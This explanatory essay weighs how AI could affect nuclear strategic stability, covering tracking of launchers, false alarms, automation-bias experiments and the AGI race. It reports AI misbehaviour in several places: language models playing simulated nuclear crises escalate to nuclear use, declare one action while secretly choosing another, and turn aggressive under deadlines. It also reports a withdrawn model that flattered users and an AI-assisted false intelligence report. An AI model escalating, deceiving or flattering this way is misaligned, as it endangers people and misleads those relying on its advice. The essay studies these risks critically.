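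AI looks more promising for cutting communications, because it is already changing how people find weaknesses in software. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and on Venezuela in January 2026. Neither country had nuclear weapons, and a nuclear power's command network is a much harder target. The American network has more than 150 systems, and some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. Britain's submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that tell their commanders what to do if the country has been destroyed. An attacker also could not test its malware on the real network, because the attempt might look like the start of a war.

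### Why hiding may still work

In his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Edward Geist was more sceptical than in his earlier work that AI could make a disarming strike possible. He argued that some of the necessary sensor fusion may be computationally intractable, meaning that the computation required grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish it.

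Tracking objects with several sensors requires matching their reports. If two sensors each detect 20 objects, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair the reports, but a good algorithm can find the best pairing without trying them all. With three or more sensors, no known fast method is guaranteed to find the best match in every case. An AI system can still find a good match most of the time, so useful tracking remains possible. Winter-Levy is unsure he would go as far as Geist. Being right most of the time is enough for many military purposes, but a disarming strike requires much greater reliability.

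Geist also argues that the side that is hiding can use AI for deception, to decide where to move its launchers or how to make its decoys convincing. If the searcher's AI learns from what it observes, the hider can also stage misleading behaviour for it to learn from. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, a review of the book, calls Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines" one of its most inventive.

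James Fearon, whose theory of why wars happen was discussed earlier, argues more broadly that even with AI far more intelligent than people, a state would struggle to be confident that a disarming strike would succeed. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025) uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for everything from today's systems to such machines, though the term usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks.

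Fearon's main reason is complexity, since thousands of sensors, missiles, computers and people would all have to work as intended in an operation nobody had ever carried out. An AI could simulate the attack, but the results would depend on assumptions about the enemy that nobody could check. Fearon doubts that any system could give a reliable probability of success. He also points out that intelligence cannot make up for missing information. If a general chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligent machine has no way to determine the route until the general acts.

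Fearon adds that a threatened country would respond, perhaps by building more decoys or further isolating its command systems from outside networks. It could also move missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Baikal in Russia or Lake Superior in North America, where an enemy's anti-submarine forces could not reach them. It might even smuggle small nuclear weapons into the attacker's cities if the attacker had a very good missile defence. Many of these measures do not require advanced AI, so a country could fall behind in AI and still retaliate.

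Fearon's argument is convincing about a deliberate attack without a preceding crisis, but it depends on the threatened country adapting in time, which the Soviet Union did not always do. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The submarines were vulnerable at those times, although the Navy never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet force.

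Some of the countermeasures would also make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy's examples are driving mobile launchers faster and letting more junior officers order a launch. Hiding bombs in foreign cities would be far worse. A country could keep its second-strike capability in these ways and still leave everyone less safe. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore that capability could bring new dangers as well as costs.

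### The case for a vulnerable arsenal

Other writers think this understates the danger. *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* argues that accurate conventional missiles and better surveillance are already weakening confidence that nuclear forces would survive an attack, and that modern systems can detect mobile launchers. But detecting some launchers is much easier than tracking all of them until a missile arrives. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, says claims that military AI will transform deterrence involve a great deal of hype, especially from technologists.

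*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed recent argument on the other side. It argues that a disarming strike has been out of reach mainly because it would cost too much. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, a country building missile defences must spend ten times as much as its rival to keep up. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival had no comparable AI, the country building defences would have the advantage.

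Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. The leading country could then afford enough radar satellites to watch the whole world for launchers and submarine wakes, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived. The United States already expects to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028, and its Golden Dome programme is working on missile defence from space.

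On Pimpale's own figures, a tenfold saving looks hard to reach. In the accounts he uses, from the launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, production and launches would still cost 31 to 51 per cent of the original total. To reach a tenth, AI would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70 to 80 per cent, and Pimpale does not count on better robots. He shows that some of those production costs include research done by others. For example, a device that helps a satellite find its orientation can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

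A smaller saving could still be dangerous if the rival could not match it. But the satellites Pimpale describes would not always find submarines. Radar can reveal a moving submarine's wake only in certain conditions, and the lasers that might find a stationary one need clear weather. The interceptors would not be fully tested until a real nuclear war. Rivals would also see the satellites being launched and have years to respond.

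Better software could give threatened countries much less warning. Winter-Levy points out that other countries might not notice if the United States suddenly became much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects. He thinks the danger depends on whether AI improves faster than the threatened country can adapt.

### Forecasts that AI has overtaken

Some of the forecasts in this debate are already out of date. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers expected, on average, that an algorithm would be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years. Less than ten years later, AI is already doing it. Participants in the RAND workshops also considered whether progress would level off once the methods of the time had matured, which has not happened. Horowitz uses the survey to show how much experts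 disagree, and warns that the risk to second-strike forces would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most of them expect.

Forecasts that submarines will stay hidden for decades therefore deserve more caution than they did a few years ago. Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick's forecast that missile submarines are likely to remain secure for 20 years or more. AI could shorten that period by helping engineers design better sensors, but finding submarines would still require enough batteries, satellites and underwater drones to cover a huge area of ocean.

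Faster progress does less to weaken Fearon's point about testing. A brilliant AI might plan a disarming strike better than any human could, but nobody could check the plan line by line, as a computer can check a mathematical proof. A president who ordered the strike would have to trust the AI's plan and risk the country's cities on it.

### What leaders believe about AI

Fearon's argument is reassuring only if leaders accept it. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, stresses that stability depends more on what decision-makers believe about AI than on what it can do. Geist and Lohn raised this problem in 2018, and the model of pre-emption shows why it matters.

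A hypothetical country expects terrible retaliation if it attacks. It puts C1 at 90 and C2 at 100, so it would strike only if it thought the chance of an enemy attack was above 90 per cent. In a crisis it puts that chance at 5 per cent. It then comes to believe, wrongly, that the enemy's AI can find all its launchers. It thinks being struck first would leave it helpless, so it raises C2 to 150, and its threshold falls to 60 per cent. It also thinks the enemy has more reason to attack, and raises its estimate of the chance from 5 to 30 per cent. It still has no reason to strike, but a false alarm that raised its estimate by just over 30 percentage points would now give it one. Before, the alarm would have had to raise the estimate by more than 85 points.

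It would be even worse if the other side's leader wrongly believed that AI could find nearly every enemy weapon, because he would expect to lose little by striking first and might attack on an ambiguous warning. Lalwani asks whether an American president would accept an assurance that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Fearon's argument relies on the president having doubts, but automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement, could weaken those doubts.

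Fearon doubts that better odds of a successful first strike would tempt a leader into a planned attack. He worries more about each side's fear of the other in an intense crisis or early in a war. In such a crisis, the two false beliefs could reinforce each other. A country that feared for its launchers might move them out of their bases, and a rival that thought it could still find them might conclude that it had little time left to act.

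### Evidence from Russia and China

There is better evidence that Russia fears for its nuclear forces than that it fears AI in particular. In November 2015, Russian television briefly showed a secret briefing slide describing Status-6, later called Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with an enormous thermonuclear warhead. Most western observers took this to be a deliberate leak. Because communicating underwater is difficult, the drone would have to navigate across the ocean on its own. Geist and Lohn think Russia probably meant it as a last resort for retaliating after an American first strike, but western observers interpreted it as a doomsday weapon. Fearon links it to Russian worries about American missile defences, which began long before the recent advances in AI.

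Russia's choice of land-based missiles relates more directly to tracking. Around 2000, the Russian government thought mobile launchers would keep its forces safe, so it could scrap the large silo-based missiles it had inherited from the Soviet Union. It later began developing a new large silo-based missile, the Sarmat. Geist and Lohn attribute this change to fear that the United States could threaten the mobile launchers. A missile in a silo is easy to find and might not survive an attack, so Russian leaders would be under pressure to launch it before American warheads arrived. Russia's fear of tracking may therefore have made its forces more dangerous before anyone showed that the tracking worked.

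Geist and Lohn also describe a heated debate in the Russian military press about these weaknesses. Analysts there tended to assume the worst about present and future American capabilities. Their articles are weaker evidence than the missiles, because officers who describe a threat may also be arguing for a bigger budget. The American air force had a similar interest in its high estimates of Soviet missiles.

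The evidence is thinner for China, which also relies heavily on mobile missiles. Geist and Lohn wrote in 2018 that the prospect of AI finding such missiles seriously alarmed Chinese defence planners, and that both China and Russia seemed to believe the United States was trying to use AI against their nuclear forces. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. That agreement was about who decides to launch, so it is weak evidence of whether Xi thinks his launchers are safe.

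Russia and China would have some reason to be suspicious. In the late 1980s an American research project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, tried to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile missiles. The United States also wants to be able to track the launchers of smaller nuclear powers, and Russia and China fear that it could later use the same technology against them. American officials may intend to use it only against North Korea but would find that hard to prove.

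### Confidence and caution

Horowitz is less worried than many writers that governments will rush AI into their nuclear forces, because armed forces want their weapons to work and leaders want to keep control over whether to use them. Doubts about AI could therefore make governments more careful with it. He also expects attackers to hesitate, because much could go wrong between locating a mobile launcher and hitting it.

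Horowitz thinks a country's approach to AI depends largely on how secure it already feels. A country confident that it could retaliate after an attack has little to gain from a fast but unreliable system and should adopt AI more carefully. A country that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of a war may accept more risk. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, could find automation more tempting for this reason.

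American and Russian choices fit this pattern. In 2016, while the United States was developing the B-21 bomber, the general in charge of the air force's nuclear bombers and missiles said he wanted people on board, especially for nuclear missions. Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers as well as the underwater drone. But the two countries also differ in other ways. Horowitz notes that autocratic leaders may prefer machines because they do not trust their soldiers. He calls the link between confidence and caution an empirical question and says AI has been in nuclear forces for too short a time to answer it.

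Caution about using AI also differs from caution about attacking. Wohlstetter objected that a defender's own doubts do not protect it. A defender unsure whether AI can find its weapons may disperse them or prepare to launch them sooner.

Horowitz points out that some uses of AI could make a worried country feel safer. An uncrewed submarine that stayed at sea for months might be harder to destroy than one that often returned to port, so a small nuclear power that trusted it would have less reason to fire early. But there would be no crew on board to question a mistaken order.

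If Horowitz is right about confidence, better American tracking of Russian, Chinese or North Korean launchers could make those countries less sure they could retaliate, and so more willing to automate their own forces. This could happen even if the United States kept humans in charge of every American launch.

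## Warning and advice from AI systems that their users do not understand

Governments can misjudge their own machines as badly as they misjudge a rival's weapons. On 5 October 1960, a new American warning radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up the rising moon, and its computers reported a large missile attack. Armed forces now hope AI can help them tell real attacks from false alarms and decide how to respond. But modern AI learns from examples instead of following rules engineers wrote, so even its designers often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer.

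### Three false alarms

A radar measures distance by timing an echo, and an echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return. By then the radar has sent out more pulses, so the equipment can match the echo to a later pulse and calculate a distance that would fit an incoming missile. The designers of the Thule system had not allowed for this. Officers at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, had hardly any experience with the new radar and could not tell what had gone wrong. But they knew that Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made a Soviet attack that day very unlikely.

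On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the American bomber force showed a huge Soviet attack. Data for a practice exercise, on what most accounts call a training tape, had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not on board. The duty officers did not know that they were looking at an exercise, but could check the warning because they understood how the system fitted together. They bypassed the displays and contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles. The alert ended within minutes, and the air force later built a separate site for testing its warning software.

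Soviet satellites caused another alarm on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, saw warnings of five American missiles that would arrive within about 20 minutes. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* explains that the sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off unusual clouds. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would be much larger, because five missiles would provoke retaliation without doing much damage to Soviet nuclear forces. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that ground radars had detected nothing, so he reported a false alarm.

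Brookings questions whether an AI trained on the doctrine of the time would have concluded, as Petrov did, that the alarm was false. Petrov was guessing about American strategy, and another officer might have decided differently, since five missiles could have been an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch.

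The chance that an alarm is real depends on how often the system raises false alarms and how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system detects every real attack but also raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack that day is one in 1,000, the same alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being real.

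In the earlier model of pre-emption, a leader who expected terrible retaliation would strike only if more than 90 per cent sure that the alarm was real, and so would still wait. But suppose this leader wrongly believes that new AI software has cut false alarms to one day in 100,000. The leader is now 99 per cent sure that the alarm is real, and launches. The false belief has started a war, although the warning system is no worse than before. Such a mistake would be easy to make about a new system, because nobody would have a long enough record to work out its error rate.

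### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, can make people act on its mistakes or overlook a danger because no alarm has sounded. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

Trusting a system too much or too little can kill people. In 2003, American Patriot missile units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these accidents partly to failures in the automated identification system and partly to an established practice of relying on its automatic settings. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly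 identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

To find out who is most likely to rely on AI, Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether its source had already undergone "extensive testing and training".

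People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. The differences were larger when people were grouped only by how much they had heard or read about AI, at 19, 29 and 22 per cent from least to most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

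Less skilled people also changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right.

These differences are fairly small, and the estimate for the best-informed people is uncertain because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI correctly. The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The percentages therefore measure how much people relied on AI, which is not quite the same as automation bias.

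In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, the same task as in the earlier survey and compared them with 702 of its young, university-educated respondents. They looked at the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's answer themselves. When the AI was wrong, the survey respondents followed it about 18 per cent of the time and the cadets about 8 per cent. The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser, human or AI, had been well tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it had been and in 4.6 per cent when it had not, while the survey respondents changed theirs about equally often in both cases.

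This suggests that military training can reduce automation bias, but the study does not prove it. The cadets had volunteered, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI tools were more common. They were also better at recognising aircraft, though the difference in automation bias remained when Kahn and colleagues allowed for practice scores. Training did not seem to reduce the opposite error of failing to take correct advice, which both groups made in about 45 per cent of trials, although some people may have been confident in their first answer.

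Identifying an aircraft in ten seconds is a very different task from judging a nuclear alarm. Automation bias could be stronger in a warning centre, because people make more such errors when a machine is consistently accurate, according to earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues. A warning system that has correctly shown no attack every day for 20 years gives its users plenty of reason to trust it, but no evidence of how it would perform in a real attack. A history of false alarms could instead lead users to distrust a system. Petrov's distrust of a new system was fortunate because the alarm was false, but it would have looked like algorithm aversion if the missiles had been real.

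### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Officials may also ask an AI what to do about a warning. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) would handle a nuclear crisis by having them play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. In every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced an intended action and secretly chose their actual one, which could be different. Their options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

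The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent of the games escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks.

Full nuclear war happened in three games, and Gemini chose it deliberately in one of them. The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one of those games and, in the other, a wider nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

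GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. In games without a deadline, it lost every time against the other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent of the time. Payne suggests that its training to avoid harmful answers made it reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome that reluctance. He cannot be sure that the deadline caused the change, because the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

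News coverage made the results sound more alarming than they were. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, writes that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time. That figure is the share of games in which any model used tactical nuclear weapons, not the share of decisions. Singer also endorses a headline claim that the models are more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, but no humans played these games. Other researchers, cited by Payne, did compare language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive.

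The games cannot show how a government would act. The instructions described some leaders as willing to take risks and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. Every game also produced a winner, while a real nuclear war might not produce one. Payne thinks the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. There were also only 21 games, and newer models may behave differently.

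The games are better evidence about the risks of taking a model's advice. An official who tested GPT-5.2 in scenarios without a deadline would have concluded that it was cautious, perhaps too cautious. If that official then consulted it during an ultimatum like Khrushchev's over Berlin, its advice could be far more aggressive than the official expected from the tests.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

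A government might want its rivals to believe that a machine could launch its nuclear weapons, because they may doubt that a human leader would carry out a suicidal threat. A computer would carry it out without delay unless someone had programmed it to wait.

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable. They asked British members of parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO countries not to help. Some participants read an ambiguous threat, while others read an explicit threat of nuclear attack, either on human orders or through an automated system.

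Explicit threats were more believable than ambiguous ones and made people more willing to give in. The evidence that automation added to these effects was weaker, and Schwartz and Horowitz call it "somewhat inconsistent" across their three samples. In a later War on the Rocks article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) state more firmly that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down, but their original wording better reflects the strength of the evidence.

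Automated threats also had drawbacks for the side making them. Compared with ambiguous threats, they made the public see Russia as more dangerous, support more military spending and support nuclear disarmament less. The public also thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, but the members of parliament did not.

The earlier model of a crisis shows why such a threat might work. Suppose again that a leader can accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 5 per cent. Standing firm is worthwhile if the leader thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a human would carry out the threat, but not if automation raises that chance to 10 per cent.

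But in a real crisis, the threatened government would have to decide whether the system existed and was switched on. Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles would be a good reason for doubt. If NATO dismissed a real automated system as a bluff, it might do something that triggered a launch, and Russian leaders might be unable to stop the launch. Such a threat can deter safely only if the rival also understands the system.

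The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once someone had switched it on, its sensors monitored Soviet territory for the radiation, ground shocks and changes in air pressure caused by a nuclear explosion. If it detected an explosion and had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to a junior official in a protected bunker. The system was defensive and meant to guarantee retaliation, and a human would still have made the final decision.

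### Would keeping humans in charge be enough?

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a Dead Hand of its own. Singer thinks no government is likely to let AI decide on nuclear war. Leaders, especially autocrats, are reluctant to give up their most important decisions. Armed forces also have little need for AI in choosing nuclear targets, which are mostly large and selected in advance. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is only modest evidence, because China could be keeping such a project secret.

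Dead Hand is a partial exception to Singer's argument. Soviet leaders kept the decision to launch for themselves while they were alive but arranged for someone else to make it if they were killed. A government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might again delegate some authority in advance.

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that keeping humans in charge would not remove the danger, because today's systems could overwhelm leaders with information and make ordinary errors of judgement worse. One such error is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of deaths.

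Slovic and Lin illustrate this with an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults imagined a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. One group could choose instead to end the war sooner with a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 31.6 per cent supported doing so. In another group, 27.6 per cent supported an attack that would kill 2 million. When people later saw both options together, support for the larger attack fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent because the smaller attack looked better by comparison. Slovic and Lin point out that nobody in the experiment had received false information.

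The experiment shows that the choice of which options to present can influence a decision even when every fact is correct. An AI system that drafted a president's options could influence the decision in the same way, as human advisers already do. The experiment did not involve AI, so it cannot show that AI makes the numbing worse.

Accurate warnings can mislead people too. Slovic and Lin imagine an AI that correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, and a worried official who thinks the enemy may be preparing to attack. Something similar happened without AI in November 1983, during the NATO exercise Able Archer. According to Brookings, Soviet intelligence saw NATO forces loading warheads onto aircraft but could not tell that they were dummies. Soviet forces then prepared real weapons, and American intelligence noticed. An American air force general, Leonard Perroots, realised what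 was happening and advised against responding in kind. He needed to understand why the Soviet forces were getting ready, and better sensors would not have helped him much with that.

Singer agrees that AI could make humans more likely to start a nuclear war. He notes that leaders in the United States and Pakistan have already reacted to AI-generated images and shared them online. He also worries that manoeuvring missiles that use AI to avoid defences could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Satellites might still detect the launch, but leaders could have less time to learn where the missile was going. The officers who checked the sensors in 1979 needed several minutes, and with a shorter warning they might have had to decide before they finished.

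### How AI enters the picture

The Pentagon seems to be in no hurry to put AI into its nuclear forces. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. They found that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to military planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although nuclear projects continued in areas such as cybersecurity. But according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), AI is already entering nuclear systems without adequate safeguards.

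Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a nuclear system. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American air force general, found no evidence that any nuclear power intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. He was more worried about the many ordinary intelligence and communications systems that supply information to those command systems. Leaders might not know that AI had shaped what they were reading. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

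Disclosing the use of AI matters because reports that seem to confirm each other may share the same error. Suppose three analysts each have a one in ten chance of wrongly reporting an attack. If they work independently, the chance that all three are wrong is one in 1,000. If they all rely on the same AI summary, it could be as high as one in ten. A leader who did not know they shared a summary would be far too confident in their reports. In 1979, officers could tell that the attack warning was false because they had sensor data that had not passed through the faulty system.

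A false report can spread even while humans remain in charge, as happened in spring 2026 during the war with Iran. An intelligence report that reached commanders across the American military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and someone had used AI to help produce it, according to unnamed sources quoted in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026). *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) recounts that officials discovered the error shortly before they were due to intercept the ship.

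This case is good evidence for the concern that Slovic and Lin share with Shanahan. The AI had no authority, yet its error nearly led to a confrontation with a nuclear power. But human checks did work, though late, and intercepting a ship is far from nuclear war. One case also cannot show whether AI makes such errors more common. American analysts in the 1950s produced badly mistaken estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles without AI.

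### Could AI prevent false alarms?

AI might also have spared officers some of the false alarms they faced. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses speed, shape and altitude to assess whether an object is likely to be a missile. Other systems could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect unusual readings that suggest a faulty sensor. They could also combine satellite and radar data faster than human analysts can.

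Such tools would probably have helped in 1960, since the moon does not move like a missile. They might have helped in 1983 if their training data had included examples of sunlight reflecting off high clouds. But that reflection was unusual, and AI systems are often least reliable when inputs differ from their training data. In 1979, software that checked whether the tracks looked like missiles could have made matters worse, because the tracks came from an exercise designed to look like a real attack. Software that compared the display with the original sensor readings would have exposed the error, but officers made that comparison without AI.

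Better software could reduce false alarms without missing more real attacks, improving on the trade-off in Schelling's example of the seagull and the plane. But its designers would have trouble proving this. They can test it on ordinary missile launches and old false alarms, but as Singer notes, there is no data from a nuclear war. A rival could also try to disguise its missiles as something the software was trained to ignore.

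## 2025–2026: The race to general AI and the fear of preventive attack

American and Chinese companies are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broadly human-level AI. A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate all the others might attack a rival's laboratories or data centres before the rival built AGI. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks such conflicts would arise mainly because governments didn't know how far their rivals had progressed. In the 2025 collection she wrote with colleagues, she concludes that a fast race would be safer than a slow one, as long as rivals could see each other's progress.

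### The argument for a fast race

Kreps begins with the security dilemma, which Jervis described in 1978. One state arms to protect itself, but its rival cannot tell that the purpose is defensive, assumes the worst and arms too. She thinks AI makes this worse because there are no missiles to count and much of the progress is hidden in private code, data and computing clusters. The longer governments expect AGI without knowing who is close to it, the more chances they have to misjudge each other. As a precedent, she cites the period from 1945 to 1962, when, in her account, deep uncertainty led to repeated crises over Korea, Berlin and Cuba.

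A quick transition would shorten the dangerous period. Kreps argues that AGI could then help governments understand each other, for example by forecasting how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. Countries could run their own systems but agree on common assumptions and testing methods, so that their leaders at least started from similar forecasts.

American and Soviet leaders were unsure about a great deal, but their uncertainty does not explain most of the crises Kreps lists. Stalin approved the Korean War after the communist victory in China had improved his chances, and Khrushchev pressed his demands over Berlin because he was overconfident. The missile gap fits her argument better, since ignorance fed an arms race. But learning the truth did not prevent the Cuban crisis, which came thirteen months after satellites had exposed the Soviet weakness, partly because Khrushchev wanted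 to catch up.

A visible AI race could cause the same trouble. A government that could see its rival's progress would be reassured if it had overestimated the rival, but alarmed if it discovered that it was losing. Agreeing on the facts would not remove the commitment problem Fearon described, in which a rising state cannot bind itself to stay moderate. Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that advanced AI makes this problem particularly severe. A settlement lasts only if breaking it brings a serious penalty, mainly reduced trade and military cooperation from other countries. A country that expected AGI to make it far stronger than everyone else might not care much about losing that cooperation.

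The forecasting systems are also a weak point. Karl Mueller, whose chapter stresses what leaders believe about AI, expects decisions to go to war to be among the hardest things for AGI to predict, because many factors affect them and there are few past wars to learn from. Kreps warns that leaders could treat a system's output as neutral truth. She also admits that a country could lose by revealing its progress while its rival hid its own. Her proposal therefore depends on enough openness for governments to see test results and the amount of computing power behind a system, which speed alone would not provide.

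### How long the race might last

Kreps assumed in 2025 that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, or between 2040 and 2055. This was broadly in line with a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose combined estimate gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047 (cited in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

More recent forecasts give much shorter timelines. The AI Futures Project wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development considerably. Its forecasters gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 per cent, as Digg reported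 that month in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. These forecasts use different definitions and could be wrong, but if they are right, little remains of the long wait that worried Kreps.

If they are right, governments may get the speed that Kreps wanted but not the visibility. Washington and Beijing would have a year or two to agree on what to disclose and how to respond when a system makes a dangerous error. Military power may change more slowly than the technology. Mueller, who did not expect AGI before the 2030s, assumed that armed forces and governments would need more than a few years after its arrival to make wide use of it. If AGI had arrived but not yet changed the military balance, a rival might think it had a last chance to act.

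### The argument against speed

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that competition makes people cut corners. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if competitors do. Companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users. Brundage concedes that testing is shorter partly because methods have improved, but in that case companies should also have been catching more faults before release.

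This is good evidence that competition has made companies hasty, but weaker evidence about war, because it involves a flattering chatbot rather than an international crisis. Brundage connects the two by assuming that armed forces will feel the same pressure to keep up and will hand more decisions to machines.

One result could be what he calls a flash war, after the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in the American stock market. Each side's automated systems would react to the other's and do serious damage before either side's leaders understood what was happening. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy had twelve days between seeing the photographs and hearing that Khrushchev would withdraw the missiles. Brundage thinks that hotlines might be too slow for a conflict between machines.

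He also fears a state would attack to stop a rival from getting a decisive form of AI. He calls this pre-emptive war, though most of his examples are preventive in the sense used here. The superpowers had years after 1945 to work out rules and ways of communicating, while progress in AI can change the competition within weeks or months. A government that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear forces might feel it could not wait for better information.

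Kreps and Brundage can both be right about their own half of the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slow transition takes 20 years and carries a 1 per cent risk of war each year. The total risk is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

Cutting the transition to three years would reduce this to about 3 per cent if the yearly risk stayed the same. But if haste and fear raised the yearly risk to 8 per cent, the total would be

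1 − 0.92³ ≈ 22 per cent.

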